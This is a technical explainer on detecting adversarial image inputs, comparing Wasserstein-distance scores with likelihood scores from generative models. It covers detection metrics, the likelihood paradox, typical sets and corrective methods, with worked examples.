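# Detecting adversarial inputs with the Wasserstein distance or with likelihood

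## Adversarial inputs, detection scores and the two measures

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Detection methods usually compute one number per input, called a detection score, which should be low for ordinary inputs and high for manipulated ones. The score can be the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far an input lies from examples of ordinary data, or it can be based on the likelihood that a probability model of ordinary data assigns to the input.

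The best-known adversarial input is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed its pixel values by 0.007 up or down, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. A person cannot see the difference, but GoogLeNet, an image classifier, now labels the picture a gibbon, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes it. The direction of each change came from the formula

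$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),$$

where $J$ is the training loss of a network with parameters $\theta$ on image $x$ with label $y$. Every pixel moves the way that raises the loss. In a linear unit with $n$ weights of average size $m$, the best such change adds $\epsilon m n$ to the output, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel moves by more than $\epsilon$.

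One remedy is to train a classifier to label altered images correctly too, but this lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 hardened classifiers with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, the most robust model labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Under attack, the most robust model's accuracy falls to 75.28%.

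A detector refuses suspicious inputs without changing the classifier. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes what can happen after a refusal: a human reviews the upload, a face-recognition gate asks for a second factor, or a car stops safely when it meets a stop sign with a sticker on it. These responses make sense only if a false alarm does less harm than a missed attack.

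*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, against a worst-case attacker, refusing altered inputs is not much easier than classifying them correctly. A detector that withstands every alteration of size up to $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier that withstands alterations up to $\epsilon/2$. When the detector refuses an input, the classifier searches within $\epsilon/2$ of it for an input that the detector accepts, and uses that input's label. The search is far too slow to be practical, but it needs no extra training data, and data seems to be what limits robust classifiers. Tramèr used the proof to check the plausibility of results for 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the claimed results implied classifiers far more robust than the best then known. High detection rates against a fully informed attacker therefore deserve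 suspicion. Catching attacks that ignore the detector is an easier problem, and a good deal of the published evidence concerns only that.

### From a score to an alarm

A detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that raise an alarm, and the detection rate (or true positive rate) is the share of manipulated inputs that do. Suppose five ordinary inputs score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and four manipulated inputs score 4, 6, 7 and 9. Moving the threshold trades one rate against the other:

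| Threshold | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 40% | 100% |
| 5.5 | 20% | 75% |
| 8.5 | 0% | 25% |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes detection performance across all thresholds. The curve plots detection rate against false positive rate, and the area under it equals the probability that a random manipulated input scores higher than a random ordinary one. In the example, the manipulated input scores higher in 16 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.8. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 means the score separates the two kinds of input perfectly.

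In practice, a defender can set the threshold from ordinary inputs alone. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) set it at the 95th percentile of the scores of clean inputs, separately for each predicted class, and measured a false positive rate of about 5.5% on CIFAR-10. They then attacked their own detector, trying to fool it and the classifier at the same time. The AUROC was 79%, close to that of the toy example, but the detector caught only 21.5% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, and 39% at 5%.

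A detector with a respectable AUROC can perform worse than that. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector had an AUROC of 71.5% against one attack, but a detection rate of only 2.4% at a 5% false positive rate. Flagging 5% of inputs at random would have caught about twice as many. The manipulated inputs scored higher than most ordinary ones, but seldom high enough to pass a practical threshold.

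The rarity of manipulated inputs also matters. If one input in a thousand is manipulated, a 5% false positive rate produces about 50 false alarms for every manipulated input, whether or not the detector catches it. AUROC does not reflect this. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) warned against relying on AUROC when one class is much rarer than the other.

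### Adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs

Much of the evidence on both measures comes from the related task of detecting out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data, whether or not anyone manipulated them. The usual test, which *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes, is to train a network on one dataset and use other datasets as the outliers. For example, a network trained on the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10 can be tested on the house numbers in SVHN, which are out of distribution even though nobody manipulated them. Someone did manipulate the panda image, but it is almost identical, pixel by pixel, to an ordinary photograph.

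The two categories can still overlap. An altered image may have ordinary pixels but produce unusual internal responses in the classifier, and *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception* (2026) lists detectors that treat adversarial inputs as outliers among those responses. But a detector's success on images of house numbers is weak evidence that it can detect attacks, because those images aren't adapted to evade it. An attacker who knows the score can search for an alteration that fools the classifier and keeps the score low.

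### Densities, and the models that supply them

A probability density is a non-negative function $p(x)$ whose integral over a region gives the probability that a random draw lands there. The density can exceed 1, so it is not a probability. The log-likelihood of an input is $\log p(x)$, and the likelihood score is its negative, $-\log p(x)$, so a high score marks an input as suspicious. For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is 0.399 at 0 and 0.0044 at 3, and the likelihood scores are 0.92 and 5.42. Taking the logarithm keeps the arithmetic manageable for images, where the density is often a product of thousands of factors.

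Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on hypothesis tests, to identify the ideal score for out-of-distribution detection. If $p_{\mathrm{id}}$ is the density of ordinary inputs and $p_{\mathrm{ood}}$ that of the outliers, the ratio $p_{\mathrm{ood}}(x)/p_{\mathrm{id}}(x)$ attains the highest possible detection rate at every false positive rate. The same holds for manipulated inputs if they follow a fixed distribution. A defender has plenty of ordinary data for estimating the denominator, but seldom knows what the next attack will look like and so usually cannot estimate the numerator. The likelihood score uses only the denominator, so it is guaranteed to rank inputs as the ideal ratio does only if the numerator is constant.

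Even the denominator has to be modelled. Strasman (2026) points out in *A Stochastic Analysis Perspective on Diffusion Models* that a finite set of training examples has no density. A model has to supply one by spreading probability between and around the examples. Generative models produce new samples resembling their training data, but only some of them provide a density that can be computed.

Autoregressive models do. They put the parts of an input in order and predict each part from those before it, so that

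$$\log p(x) = \sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}).$$

Normalizing flows do too. A flow is an invertible map $f$ from inputs to a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian with density $p_Z$, and the change-of-variables rule gives

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(f(x)) + \log \left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The last term accounts for how much the map stretches or squeezes space around $x$.

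A generative adversarial network (GAN) provides samples but not the probability density of a given image. Its generator turns random noise into images and is trained against a second network, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones.

Variational autoencoders and diffusion models lie in between. A variational autoencoder compresses an input into a short code and reconstructs it. Its training objective is a lower bound on $\log p(x)$, so it gives an approximate likelihood, but the gap between the bound and the true value is unknown. A diffusion model learns to undo noise step by step. Its network learns the gradient of the log-density of noisy data, and recovering the log-density of a clean input requires a bound or a numerical integration over many steps.

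### The Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance needs no density. It compares two distributions $P$ and $Q$ directly, and either may be a bare set of points, so a GAN's samples or the training set itself will serve. The definition rests on couplings. A coupling of $P$ and $Q$ is a joint distribution of a pair $(X, Y)$ in which $X$ alone follows $P$ and $Y$ alone follows $Q$. It amounts to a transport plan, which fixes how much of the mass at each point of $P$ goes to each point of $Q$. The order-1 distance is the average length of a move under the cheapest plan:

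$$W_1(P,Q) = \inf_{(X,Y)} \mathbb{E}\,\|X - Y\|.$$

The order-2 distance averages squared lengths and takes the root at the end:

$$W_2(P,Q) = \Big(\inf_{(X,Y)} \mathbb{E}\,\|X - Y\|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The ground cost is the quantity being averaged, here a distance or its square. Squaring the distance gives long moves disproportionate weight. When $P$ is a single input, only one plan is possible, so no minimisation is needed.

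A small example shows how this differs from comparing probabilities. Put a reference distribution on three positions of a line, and let two shifts each take 0.3 of the mass away from position 0:

| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference $P$ | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Near shift | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Far shift | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard way to compare distributions through their probabilities, is $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P) = \sum_x Q(x)\log\big(Q(x)/P(x)\big)$. For the near shift it is

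$$0.5\log\tfrac{0.5}{0.8} + 0.4\log\tfrac{0.4}{0.1} + 0.1\log\tfrac{0.1}{0.1} \approx 0.32.$$

The far shift's divergence is also 0.32, because the formula has the same three terms in a different order and does not use the positions 0, 1 and 10.

The Wasserstein distance does depend on how far the mass moves. The near shift moves 0.3 of the mass by one step, so $W_1 = 0.3$. The far shift moves the same amount by ten steps, so $W_1 = 3$. For order 2, the near shift gives $W_2 = \sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$. For the far shift, sending 0.3 straight from 0 to 10 gives an average squared distance of 30. The best plan instead sends 0.2 from 0 to 10, 0.1 from 0 to 1, and the 0.1 that was at 1 to 10. This lowers the average to $20 + 0.1 + 8.1 = 28.2$, so $W_2 = \sqrt{28.2} \approx 5.3$.

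The likelihood score behaves like the divergence because, if inputs come from $Q$ and the model's distribution is $P$, the average score equals the entropy of $Q$ plus $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$. Paplhám and colleagues use this identity for prediction losses. Here the average score is 1.26 for both shifts. If $Q$ puts any mass where $P$ has none, the divergence is infinite, however near or far that mass is from the reference data.

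Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective*, draw a similar pair of shifts to argue for the Wasserstein distance. In their image experiment, they trained a classifier on handwritten digits, used pictures of clothing as the outliers, and scored each image by how far the classifier's output probabilities were from uniform. The AUROC was only slightly higher with the Wasserstein distance (85.3%) than with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (84.5%). Class labels have no obvious distances between them, so the Wasserstein distance probably had little geometry to use.

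Sensitivity to distance can also be misleading. Measured in pixels, the altered panda image is extremely close to the original, while harmlessly shifting the original a few pixels sideways can move it much farther away. Whether a density falls steeply over a very short step depends on the model. The definitions alone therefore don't determine whether the Wasserstein distance or likelihood better separates manipulated inputs from ordinary ones, or how much computation and data each needs.

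## Likelihood as a detection score

A likelihood score can detect an invisible alteration only if the model's density falls steeply when the input changes very slightly. The density of photographs often falls this way because neighbouring pixels usually have nearly the same brightness, and small independent changes to each pixel disturb that pattern even when a person sees no difference.

*Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* (Pope, Balaji and Feizi, 2019) calculates the effect for a Gaussian density, which falls fastest from the mean along the direction in which the data vary least. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a standard deviation of 50 brightness levels, and their correlation is 0.99. Starting from the mean, a step of length 10 lowers the log-density by 0.01 if it brightens both pixels equally, but by 2 if it brightens one and darkens the other by the same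 amount. A drop of 2 divides the density by more than seven.

Deep models can react far more strongly. Pope and colleagues altered a photograph of a frog by at most 8 brightness levels, choosing the changes to lower its likelihood under Glow, a normalizing flow trained on CIFAR-10. The score rose from 1.6 to 150. But an alteration chosen to fool a classifier does not necessarily lower the likelihood.

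### How a model computes the density of an image

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN goes through these numbers in a fixed order, typically row by row from the top left. At each step, it takes the earlier numbers as input and outputs a probability for each of the 256 possible values of the next one. The probability of the image is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to the 3,072 actual values. A value's probability is high in a patch of blue sky, where it is easy to predict, and low at the edge of a leaf.

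Researchers usually report the score per value, with logarithms to base 2. For an image of $D$ values,

$$\text{bits per dimension} = -\frac{1}{D}\log_2 p(x).$$

A model that gave every value the same probability, 1/256, would score 8 bits per dimension on any image. A score of 3 means that the model gave the actual values a geometric mean probability of 1/8. The unit comes from data compression, where a lossless compressor built on the model would need about that many bits to store each value.

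A flow computes the density in one pass. For a general transformation of 3,072 numbers, the change-of-variables rule requires the determinant of a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix. Flows such as Glow avoid this with coupling layers. A coupling layer splits its input into two halves, $a$ and $b$, and outputs

$$\big(a,\; s(a)\odot b + t(a)\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and neural networks compute the scales $s(a)$ and shifts $t(a)$. Since $a$ passes through unchanged, anyone can recompute the scales and shifts from the output and solve for $b$, so the layer is invertible as long as no scale is zero. The log-determinant is just the sum of $\log|s_j(a)|$ over the scales.

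For example, a layer that scales $b$ by 0.5 and then shifts it by 1 maps an "image" of two numbers, $a = 1$ and $b = 3$, to $(1, 2.5)$. A standard Gaussian has log-density −5.46 there, and the scale contributes $\log 0.5 = -0.69$, so the log-density of the input is −6.16. A real flow stacks dozens of such layers, mixes the values between layers so that every value gets transformed, and adds up the contributions. The result is a density over continuous values. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, each of the 256 levels has a width of 1/256, so adding $\log_2 256 = 8$ to the bits per dimension makes the figure comparable with PixelCNN's.

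### PixelDefend and its replication

In *PixelDefend* (2017), Yang Song, Taesup Kim and colleagues used PixelCNN to detect adversarial images. They argued that adversarial inputs mostly have low probability under the training distribution, whatever the attack, and flagged images whose PixelCNN likelihood was below a threshold.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues replicated the result in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). Clean CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.02 bits per dimension under their PixelCNN, or about 9,300 bits per image. They ran a standard attack that ignored the detector and changed each value by at most 8 levels. A threshold of 4.68 bits per dimension caught 99.7% of the altered images, with a false positive rate of 1%. At that threshold, the PixelCNN assigns the actual pixel values an average probability of about 1/26, compared with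 1/8 for clean images, so the attack had made the pixels much harder to predict from their neighbours.

When the attacker took the density model into account, detection at the same threshold fell to 0%.

PixelDefend mainly proposed repairing images rather than rejecting them. Before classification, it adjusts pixels within a small range to raise the image's likelihood. This defense also did poorly against a stronger attack. Uesato and colleagues measured its accuracy at 75% against the strongest attack from the original evaluation and about 10% against the stronger one.

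### Classifiers built from densities

PixelDefend's density model was separate from the classifier that it protected, so the two could depend on different features of an image. A generative classifier uses the same densities for both jobs. It learns a density $p(x \mid y)$ for each class $y$ and classifies with Bayes' rule:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}.$$

For an altered image of a cat to be classified as a dog, the model must assign it a higher likelihood as a dog than as a cat. A good model should still assign it a lower likelihood than it gives typical images of dogs.

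Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, built generative classifiers from variational autoencoders. They tested two detection scores, the likelihood score $-\log p(x)$ and the joint score $-\log p(x, \hat y)$, where $\hat y$ is the predicted class. The joint score can flag an image that is typical overall but unusual for its predicted class. They set the detection thresholds to give a 5% false positive rate, and their attacks targeted the classifier without trying to evade the detector.

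On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, both scores caught the attacks once the changes reached 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, when the distortion was plain to see. The fully generative classifiers labelled fewer than half of CIFAR-10's photographs correctly, so the experiment on that set used only airplanes and frogs, where accuracy was about 90%. Both scores missed changes of 0.1 to these photographs, even though a person could see them. Li and colleagues suspected that the failure came from measuring error pixel by pixel, which suits natural images badly. Joint-score detection worked much better when they modelled the internal features of an ordinary classifier instead of the pixels.

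They also attacked the classifier and detector together. Weakening the detector made the digits harder to misclassify, and they concluded that an attacker could not beat both at once, but their figures are less reassuring. On MNIST, the most effective joint attack left about 22% of digits both misclassified and undetected, compared with about 6% for an attack on the classifier alone. On airplanes and frogs, a joint attack fooled one of the classifiers on about 70% of images, and the detector caught about 1%.

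Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) proved in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* that even a nearly perfect density model is not guaranteed to close the gap. They constructed a pair of classes for which the model can be arbitrarily close to the true distribution, in Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions, while an attacker can still undetectably flip the label of about half of all inputs with a tiny step.

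This can happen, for example, with two equally common classes in 3,072 dimensions. Suppose class 0 has 99.9% of its mass in a thin shell between radius 1 and radius 1.01, and 0.1% in the ball inside the shell. Class 1 has a millionth of its mass in that ball and the rest far away. An input in the ball is then a thousand times more likely to belong to class 0 than to class 1.

Suppose the model matches class 1 exactly but spreads class 0 evenly over the whole ball of radius 1.01. In so many dimensions, nearly all the volume lies close to the surface, and the inner ball holds only $1.01^{-3072} \approx 5 \times 10^{-14}$ of it. The model has misplaced only 0.1% of class 0, and the divergence between truth and model is about 0.01. But inside the inner ball, it gives odds of roughly 20 million to one for class 1. Almost half of all inputs lie in the shell, and a step of at most 0.01 moves any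 of them into the inner ball, where the model confidently gives the wrong label. The step also increases the density the model assigns to the input, so the likelihood score does not flag it.

Nothing says that photographs have this geometry. The proof rules out a general guarantee, and leaves open how well detection works on real data.

Fetaya and colleagues tested that with a class-conditional version of Glow, which reached 99% accuracy on MNIST and 84% on CIFAR-10. One attack, adapted to the detector, never succeeded undetected on MNIST but did so on every CIFAR-10 image, even though the CIFAR-10 threshold was strict enough to reject 21.4% of clean images. Before it was adapted, the same attack had already gone undetected on about 70% of the CIFAR-10 images. A gradient-based attack succeeded undetected on at most 6% of them, with or without adaptation. The 99.7% in the PixelDefend replication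 therefore depends partly on the attack that produced the images.

To find out why the datasets differed, they blended pairs of images from different classes. An image halfway between a 3 and a 7 doesn't look like anything a person would write, and the MNIST model gave such blends low likelihoods. Only 0.5% of the MNIST pairs had blends that all passed the threshold. On CIFAR-10, every blend of all 1,179 pairs passed, and the blends were on average slightly more likely than the original photographs.

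When Fetaya and colleagues placed MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 backgrounds, accuracy stayed at 98%, but blends of two images again received ordinary likelihood scores. The background seems to be responsible. Most of the bits in a photograph describe texture, lighting and position, and very few depend on the class. With ten classes, knowing the label can save at most 3.3 of the roughly 10,000 bits needed to describe an image. To be 99.999% sure of a label, a model needs a gap of only about 20 bits between the right class and the wrong ones. Scores vary by much more than that between clean images, so an image with the wrong label doesn't stand out.

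### Why other datasets can look more ordinary than the training data

The blended photographs are one case of a wider problem, often called the likelihood paradox. Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2019 that models trained on CIFAR-10 give higher likelihoods to the house numbers of SVHN than to CIFAR-10 images. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, saw the same with Glow, and found that models trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, give higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing.

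Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, measured an AUROC of 2.6% for a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN. Reversing the score would raise this to 97.4%. But a flow trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 99.7% without reversal, so a defender would have to know when to reverse the score.

Let ordinary inputs follow $P$, outliers $Q$, and let $p_\theta$ be the model. The average likelihood score is entropy plus divergence, so subtracting that of ordinary inputs from that of outliers gives

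$$\mathrm{H}(Q) - \mathrm{H}(P) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\|p_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(P\|p_\theta).$$

Kim and Yoon take this decomposition from earlier work by Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. The last term vanishes for a perfect model, but the total is still negative if $\mathrm{H}(P)$ exceeds $\mathrm{H}(Q)$ by more than the remaining divergence. On average, outliers then look less suspicious than ordinary inputs because they are simpler. For example, images of house numbers are mostly smooth surfaces with a few strokes, and so are simpler than CIFAR-10 images, which often contain detailed textures such as fur and foliage.

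The effect grows with the number of dimensions. Suppose the model is perfect, each value of an ordinary input is Gaussian with standard deviation 1.1, and each value of an outlier is Gaussian with standard deviation 1. Outliers then score 0.087 lower per value on average. The AUROC is 47% with one value, about 30% with 30 values, and practically zero with 3,072.

Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy directly by adding random noise to the SVHN images. The AUROC approached 100% once the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, although the images still showed house numbers and only their complexity had changed. This also helps explain why likelihood does well against attacks that leave noise-like traces. An alteration that makes an image smoother can lower the score.

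Imperfect models may add to the problem. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2021 that the paradox comes from errors in the estimated density, and Kirichenko and colleagues traced it to flows that learn local pixel correlations instead of content. Both explanations are compatible with the entropy argument, which shows only that removing every error would not solve the problem.

### The typical set

In high dimensions, the points with the highest density can be far from where samples fall. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, but its samples lie about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$ away, almost all between 53 and 58. The density falls with distance from the origin, but the volume at a given distance grows so fast that the region near the origin contains practically no probability. The region where almost all samples fall is called the typical set.

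At the origin the likelihood score is 2,823, in natural logarithms. For a typical sample it is about 4,359. A detector that flags high scores would pass the origin as the most ordinary input possible, although nobody would ever draw it. (The Wasserstein score, the average distance to samples, is lower at the origin too.)

This suggests flagging inputs with unusually high likelihood as well as those with low likelihood. For a flow, one can instead check whether the transformed image lies at the expected distance from the origin. The theory only partly fits real flows. Choi and colleagues found that Glow placed CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA, a dataset of faces, at average distances between 42 and 54, so even the training distribution was closer to the origin than the theoretical distance of 55.4.

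### The density depends on the coordinates

The density of a data point depends on the coordinates used to record it. Let $u$ be a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Its density is 1 everywhere, so no value is more suspicious than another. Recording $v = u^2$ keeps the same information, since $u = \sqrt{v}$, but the density of $v$ is $1/(2\sqrt{v})$. The draw $u = 0.1$ becomes $v = 0.01$ with density 5, and $u = 0.9$ becomes $v = 0.81$ with density 0.56. In the new coordinates, the second draw has one-ninth the density of the first, so it looks less likely.

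Multiplying all pixel values by a constant changes every score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same, but a nonlinear change can reorder the images. Pixel values in an ordinary image file are a nonlinear function of the light that reached the camera, so a perfect density model of the stored values and a perfect density model of the light intensities could disagree about which photographs are suspicious. Le Lan and Dinh made the general point in 2021 that even a perfect model cannot guarantee detection, because the result depends on how the data are represented.

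### A density is not a likelihood ratio

Unlike a density alone, the ratio $p_{\mathrm{ood}}(x)/p_{\mathrm{id}}(x)$ does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. The ratio is also the best possible score when both distributions are fixed, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

The reason is the same as for spending a limited budget. Flagging a kind of input costs false alarms, in proportion to how common it is among ordinary inputs, and gains detections, in proportion to how common it is among manipulated ones. The best plan buys the most detections per false alarm first. Suppose there are four kinds of input:

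| Kind | Share of ordinary inputs | Share of manipulated inputs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 25% | 0.31 |
| B | 10% | 65% | 6.5 |
| C | 6% | 6% | 1 |
| D | 4% | 4% | 1 |

At a false positive rate of 10%, the ratio test flags inputs of kind B and catches 65% of manipulated inputs. The likelihood score flags the rarest kinds, C and D, and catches 10% of manipulated inputs, which is no better than flagging inputs at random.

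The likelihood score is guaranteed to match the ratio only if the numerator is constant. For images, a constant numerator describes pure noise, in which each pixel takes a random value independently of the others. The likelihood score is therefore close to the ideal test for attacks that resemble noise, but it may be a poor test for other attacks.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which each input is a single number $x$. Ordinary inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and outliers a Gaussian with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The ratio of the outlier density to the ordinary density grows steadily with $x$, so the best test flags large values, and its AUROC is 92%. The exact density of ordinary inputs is also low at very negative values, so a test based on it flags those too, which lowers the AUROC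 to 86%. A model that wrongly put the mean at minus infinity would match the best test's 92%, even though the Kullback–Leibler divergence between it and the true density is infinite.

Fitting the data well and detecting unusual inputs can also conflict in real image features. When Gaussians were fitted to the features that a classifier computes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, detection improved each time the fit was deliberately made worse. Among normalizing flows of various sizes trained on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, those that gave faces a higher likelihood weren't reliably better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. So there is little reason to expect better density models alone to solve the problem.

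### Corrections

Most corrections can be read as ways to supply the missing half of the ratio or to avoid needing it.

A likelihood-ratio method, such as that of Ren and colleagues (2019), trains a second model to capture the general background statistics of images. The score is $\log p_{\mathrm{background}}(x) - \log p(x)$, so an image's simplicity does not lower its score if the background model also assigns it a high likelihood.

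Serrà and colleagues (2020) replace the background model with an ordinary file compressor such as PNG. If the compressed image takes $L(x)$ bits, the score is $-\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$. Shorter files correspond to higher probabilities, so this is again a log-likelihood ratio.

Choi and colleagues train several models on the same data and penalise disagreement. Their criterion, called WAIC, is the average log-likelihood across the models minus its variance,

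$$\mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)],$$

and low values are suspicious. With five Glow models it flagged SVHN as foreign to CIFAR-10. It also did well on meaningless images with adversarial perturbations: a single MNIST model's likelihood had an AUROC of 0% on them, and the ensemble 100%. This puzzled its inventors, who had shown on a toy Gaussian that WAIC, like likelihood, ranks the origin as the most ordinary point. The explanation they offer is empirical. The models disagreed more about SVHN and CelebA than about CIFAR-10. Nothing guarantees such disagreement, least of all for an attacker with access to every model in the ensemble.

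Kim and Yoon compared several corrections on the same type of flow. The AUROCs, in percent, include two pairs of datasets in both directions:

| Trained on | Outliers | Likelihood | File size | Typicality (distance from origin) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.6 | 79.4 | 93.4 | 85.1 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.7 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 96.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 63.5 | 62.5 | 37.8 | 70.2 |
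| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 58.2 | 57.4 | 59.7 | 18.3 |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 97.9 | 34.1 | 0.6 | 8.7 |

All three corrections fix the well-known failure in the top row but ruin detection in the bottom row, where plain likelihood was nearly perfect. A defender who doesn't know what the outliers will look like therefore can't safely choose any of them, as the Neyman–Pearson lemma would suggest.

Kim and Yoon's method adds noise to each image before the flow scores it, and adds more if the image is unlike the training data. A pretrained image classifier measures the similarity. The AUROC was 99.2% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN and above 92% on all ten pairs of datasets they tried. But the similarity measure alone, with no flow, reached 99.5% on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and the full method beat it on only one of the ten pairs. When the flow received only the noise, the AUROC was at least as high on nine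 of the ten pairs. On these benchmarks, then, the similarity measure accounts for nearly all of the method's performance.

### Tabular data

The paradox occurs mostly with images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, trained a simple flow on each of the 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, an anomaly detection benchmark, and used the plain likelihood score. Its average AUROC was 85.8%, the best of 14 methods. It did worse than chance on one dataset, about yeast (46.5%), as did eight of the 13 other methods.

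They count a failure as paradoxical only if most other methods do clearly better, since otherwise the dataset may just be hard. None of the 47 met this criterion. The definition is lenient toward the flow because it requires a wide gap, but the conclusion doesn't depend on that. No other method beat the flow by more than 17 percentage points on any dataset, whereas on CIFAR-10 against SVHN other methods lead by more than 80.

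One reason Kim and colleagues give for likelihood working better on tables than on images is that most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, so a small difference in entropy per value adds up to less across a row. They checked this by reducing images to fewer components. For a flow trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of photos in 100 classes, and tested on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, the AUROC rose from 8% with 1,024 components to 35% with 30. That is still below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the flow still tended to assign higher likelihood to SVHN images than to CIFAR-100 images.

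The columns of a table are also less redundant than neighbouring pixels. By one estimate, CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values but vary in only about 11 independent ways, a share of 0.4%. For several of the tables, the corresponding share was between 39% and 81%. A flow trained on images can gain most of its likelihood by predicting each pixel from its neighbours, which works just as well on a smooth image from a different dataset.

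Likelihood works better on images once a neural network has turned them into a shorter list of features. ADBench contains ten such feature sets, computed from images and text, and on nine of them the flow's likelihood beat all six competing deep-learning methods. Its AUROC was 95% on features of CIFAR-10, but only 58% on features of SVHN. As with the tables, the anomalies occurred naturally, and nobody had designed them to evade the score.

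## The Wasserstein distance from one input to a set of samples

The Wasserstein distance compares two distributions, so a detector that scores a single input has to treat that input as a distribution. The natural choice is a point mass, which puts all its probability on the input.

Let $x$ be the input, and let $y_1, \ldots, y_N$ be training examples or generated samples, each carrying $1/N$ of the mass of a distribution $Q$. All the mass of the other distribution starts at $x$, so the only possible coupling pairs $x$ with each $y_i$ with probability $1/N$, and the order-1 distance is the average distance to the samples:

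$$W_1(\delta_x, Q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|x - y_i\|.$$

*Graph-based methods coupled with specific distributional distances for adversarial attack detection* (Nwaigwe, Carboni and colleagues, 2023) uses this formula to compare graphs of a network's activity. Its ground cost is the sum of absolute differences between coordinates, not the straight-line distance, but the argument is the same for any ground cost.

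For example, if the samples are at 0, 1 and 5 on a line and the input is at 4, the distances are 4, 3 and 1, so the order-1 score is 8/3, or about 2.67.

### The order-2 score depends only on the mean

With squared distances as the ground cost, the formula simplifies further. Let $m$ be the mean of the samples and write $x - y_i = (x - m) + (m - y_i)$. When the squares are expanded and averaged, the cross terms cancel because the deviations $m - y_i$ average to zero. This leaves

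$$W_2^2(\delta_x, Q) = \|x - m\|^2 + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|y_i - m\|^2 .$$

The last term is the total variance of the samples, which equals the trace of their covariance matrix $\Sigma$. In the example on the line, the mean is 2 and the variance is 14/3, so the squared score is $4 + 14/3 \approx 8.67$. Averaging the squared distances 16, 9 and 1 gives the same number.

The total variance of the reference images is the same for every input, so the order-2 score ranks inputs only by their distance from the images' mean, however many images the defender collects.

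Li and Martínez (2020), in *High-Confidence Attack Detection via Wasserstein-Metric Computations*, derive the same expression for a machine with sensors that an attacker may falsify. Their detector, which normally compares a whole window of readings, watches the residual $r$, the difference between what a sensor reports and what a model of the machine predicts. They compare two scores for a single residual, assuming Gaussian noise with mean 0 and covariance $\Sigma$:

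$$\text{chi-squared: } r^\top \Sigma^{-1} r, \qquad \text{Wasserstein: } \big(r^\top r + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma\big)^{1/2}.$$

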